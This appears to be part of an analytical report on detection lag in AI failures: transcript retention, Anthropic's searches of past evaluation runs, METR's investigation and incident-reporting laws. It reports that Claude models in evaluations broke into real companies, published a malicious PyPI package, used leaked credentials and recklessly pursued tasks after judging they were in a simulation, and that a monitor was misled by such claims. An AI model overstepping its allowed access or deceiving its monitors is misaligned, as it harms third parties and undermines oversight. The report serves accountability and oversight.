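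The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That rule didn't apply to Anthropic's evaluations, but the January incident shows how short six months can be. A company that deleted its records after six months would have lost a transcript from January by August.

Nobody knows in advance how long a failure will take to surface, so a developer has to plan for a range of delays. If the delay from cause to discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days, a developer that keeps records for 90 days will delete the record of the cause before the failure is discovered in 37% of cases. To cover 95% of cases, it has to keep records for about 270 days. The developer also has to stop routine deletion as soon as someone suspects a failure, because records can expire during the investigation.

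### Cost and privacy

Storing session records costs far less than having a model read them. A product with 10 million sessions a day, averaging 5,000 tokens each, produces about 200 gigabytes of text a day, or 73 terabytes a year. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, storing a year of records costs about $1,500 a month. Having a model read them once, at $1 per million tokens, costs about $18 million. A developer can therefore afford to store far more than it can search, and can narrow the search later when it knows what to look for.

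Privacy is a stronger reason to delete. Transcripts contain medical questions, business secrets and passwords, and the longer a company holds them, the more an intruder could steal. EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Some business customers also insist that a provider store nothing, so a later search has to rely on whatever the customer kept.

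A compromise is to delete the text of ordinary sessions early and keep only the model version, the names of the tools used, the network addresses contacted and the monitor's score. These details can show who might have been affected and when, though usually not why the system misbehaved. Keeping the full text of flagged sessions doesn't solve this problem, because monitors usually didn't flag the failures that are discovered late.

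Developers can also keep full records of a random sample of sessions. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, a 1% sample of the product's traffic will contain about 100 affected sessions a day, which is plenty for finding the fault. A sample is almost useless for finding rare incidents. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs in total, and a 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of containing at least one of those runs.

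Those incidents took place in evaluations, where the people and companies were mostly fictional, so there was little privacy reason to delete the records. Records of testing and training are the easiest to keep for years. Most failures after release will appear in customers' sessions, whose records are harder to keep.

### Anthropic's look-back searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its old cybersecurity evaluations to see whether its own models had done anything similar. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet.

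The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the systems that installed it.
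- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and began contacting the three affected organisations, then published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random 1,000 runs, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so it was right to search them all.

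#### What the July search missed

Anthropic had so many transcripts, and wanted to disclose so quickly, that it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent searches the transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned the new set, found the January incident, and disclosed it on 9 September.

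The error was in choosing which transcripts to examine. SecurityWeek describes the missing transcripts as a separate batch, so reading the original 141,006 more accurately or lowering the alarm threshold would not have uncovered the January run. A better safeguard would be to compare the list of transcripts with an independent list, such as billing records or the evaluation partner's own log of runs, and explain every run that appears on only one of them.

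In its July account, Anthropic also misjudged the runs it did find. It wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that view. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, and that they recklessly pursued the task despite possible harm. The company says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It could correct the mistake because it still had the transcripts and could rerun the models from points within them.

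#### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and logs of subordinate agents. Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that remained. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

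This is good evidence that the company had not overlooked many similar break-ins. All four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same partner, which fits a local misconfiguration better than a widespread problem. The wide search was a sensible response to an error of scope because it depended much less on guessing correctly which runs had been exposed.

The search's sensitivity determines how much a clean result should lower the estimate of undiscovered incidents. The search found all four known incidents, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. Even this lower bound may be too high, since the people who designed the search already knew about those incidents. Someone who expected two more incidents of this kind before the search should still expect about 0.2 after a clean result if the sensitivity is 90%, but about 1.1 if it is 47%.

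The first stage also limits what the search could find. An agent that deleted valuable files on an internal machine might leave no sign of internet access, and its transcript would then be among the 472 million that Claude never reviewed. The clean result doesn't cover milder incidents or anything that nobody recorded. It also doesn't cover customers' use of released models, which Anthropic's description of the transcripts doesn't mention.

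The second-stage reviewer, which runs on Claude, could also be misled by claims in other transcripts that the environment is simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors had largely accepted that claim from Mythos 5. The reviewer did recognise the Mythos 5 incident in this search, which is reassuring, but by then the incident was well known within the company.

Staff would have to read about 140 million randomly chosen transcripts from the 472 million the first stage set aside, and find no incidents, to show that at most ten remain. Planting known incidents in the collection, as with a live monitor, would test the search with far less work.

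#### METR's investigation

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them. It runs for eight weeks initially, and the two sides can extend it. METR will also examine the January incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely than the other three.

News coverage up to 28 November 2026 gives no sign that METR has published its findings on the four incidents. Two other METR reports are easy to mistake for them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is about the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. The other, published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes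 that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

METR's access has since grown. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company argues that outside evaluators can examine evidence that would be commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors if published. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and model design details.

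On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations, and promised a more detailed update. This result should count as provisional, because Anthropic's first scan missed a batch of transcripts.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

The dates for the Hugging Face breach come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from press coverage. Where a company gave only a month, the table shows the range of possible lags.

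| 2026 incident | Onset | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who noticed first | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | The victim | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and internal-model incidents | Earliest in April, other dates unknown | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, after another company's disclosure | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
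| Early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January, day unknown | August, day unknown | 9 September | Anthropic, while preparing for an outside review | Six to eight months |
| Idle-session bug in Claude Code | 26 March at the earliest | By 10 April | 23 April | Users | Up to about two weeks |

None of these discoveries began with an alarm from the developer's own monitor, so these companies depended on other people's reports for some of their most serious failures. Monitors may still have stopped other failures early enough that they never became public incidents. Few outsiders would have heard of the cases that OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents flagged, for example.

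PyPI's automated security removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour, long before Anthropic reacted to it. Nothing connected the package to an AI evaluation, so PyPI treated it like any other malicious upload. The removal protected other users but didn't alert Anthropic. If test systems labelled their outgoing traffic with an identifier and a contact address, outsiders who saw something strange could tell the right company.

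Outside testers are another source of reports. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its testing of Mythos 5, and Anthropic has said it plans to assess that incident too.

The lags in the table are probably shorter than the lags of failures in general, because the table includes only failures that someone has already found. Suppose failures begin at a steady rate throughout 2026, and people notice half of them after one month and the other half after a year. A table compiled at the end of December would contain the quickly noticed failures from the first 11 months and none of the slow ones. Its average lag would be one month, but the true average would be six and a half months.

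The table also depends on how hard each company searched. Anthropic has the longest lags partly because it searched its old records and published what it found. A company that never looked would have no long lags to report, so the table is a poor guide to which developer's systems fail most often or whose failures last longest.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of an incident's causes.

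Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines and a minimum of five years for keeping incident documentation. That minimum covers only the information companies gather about an incident, so the original logs may have been deleted before anyone knew there was one.

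California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and gives the public a way to report them too. The definition covers only deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control or from the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. As Anthropic describes them, its four incidents probably fall outside this definition, because nobody died or was physically injured and the company found no attempt to evade oversight.

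New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor's December 2025 announcement of the law says large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | When the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
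| EU code of practice | When the company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | When the developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

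Every deadline in the table starts running after someone has noticed the failure, so even a very strict one does not shorten the detection lag. If the January break-in took place on 15 January and Anthropic found it on 15 August, the lag was 212 days. A report would be due 227 days after the break-in under a 15-day deadline, and 215 days after it under a 72-hour deadline.

Detection also took much longer than disclosure for the incidents that Anthropic found in July. The earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days, and Anthropic published its account six days after finding them. Faster disclosure could have made the incidents public at most six days sooner.

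Deadlines of this kind are still useful because disclosures can warn other companies about a shared weakness. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to search its own records. But these deadlines also give developers a reason not to search their old transcripts thoroughly, since the deadline doesn't start until a search finds something. There is no evidence that any developer has avoided a search for this reason.

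Of these rules, Article 72 comes closest to addressing the detection lag, because it requires providers to look for problems before anyone reports one. But it sets no maximum time for finding them. A regulator could require providers to search their past records at fixed intervals and whenever another company discloses a new kind of failure, and to keep records long enough to make these searches worthwhile. It could also count the reporting deadline from the date on which a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the failure. That would remove the advantage of not looking, but the regulator would need the old records to decide what a careful developer would have seen.
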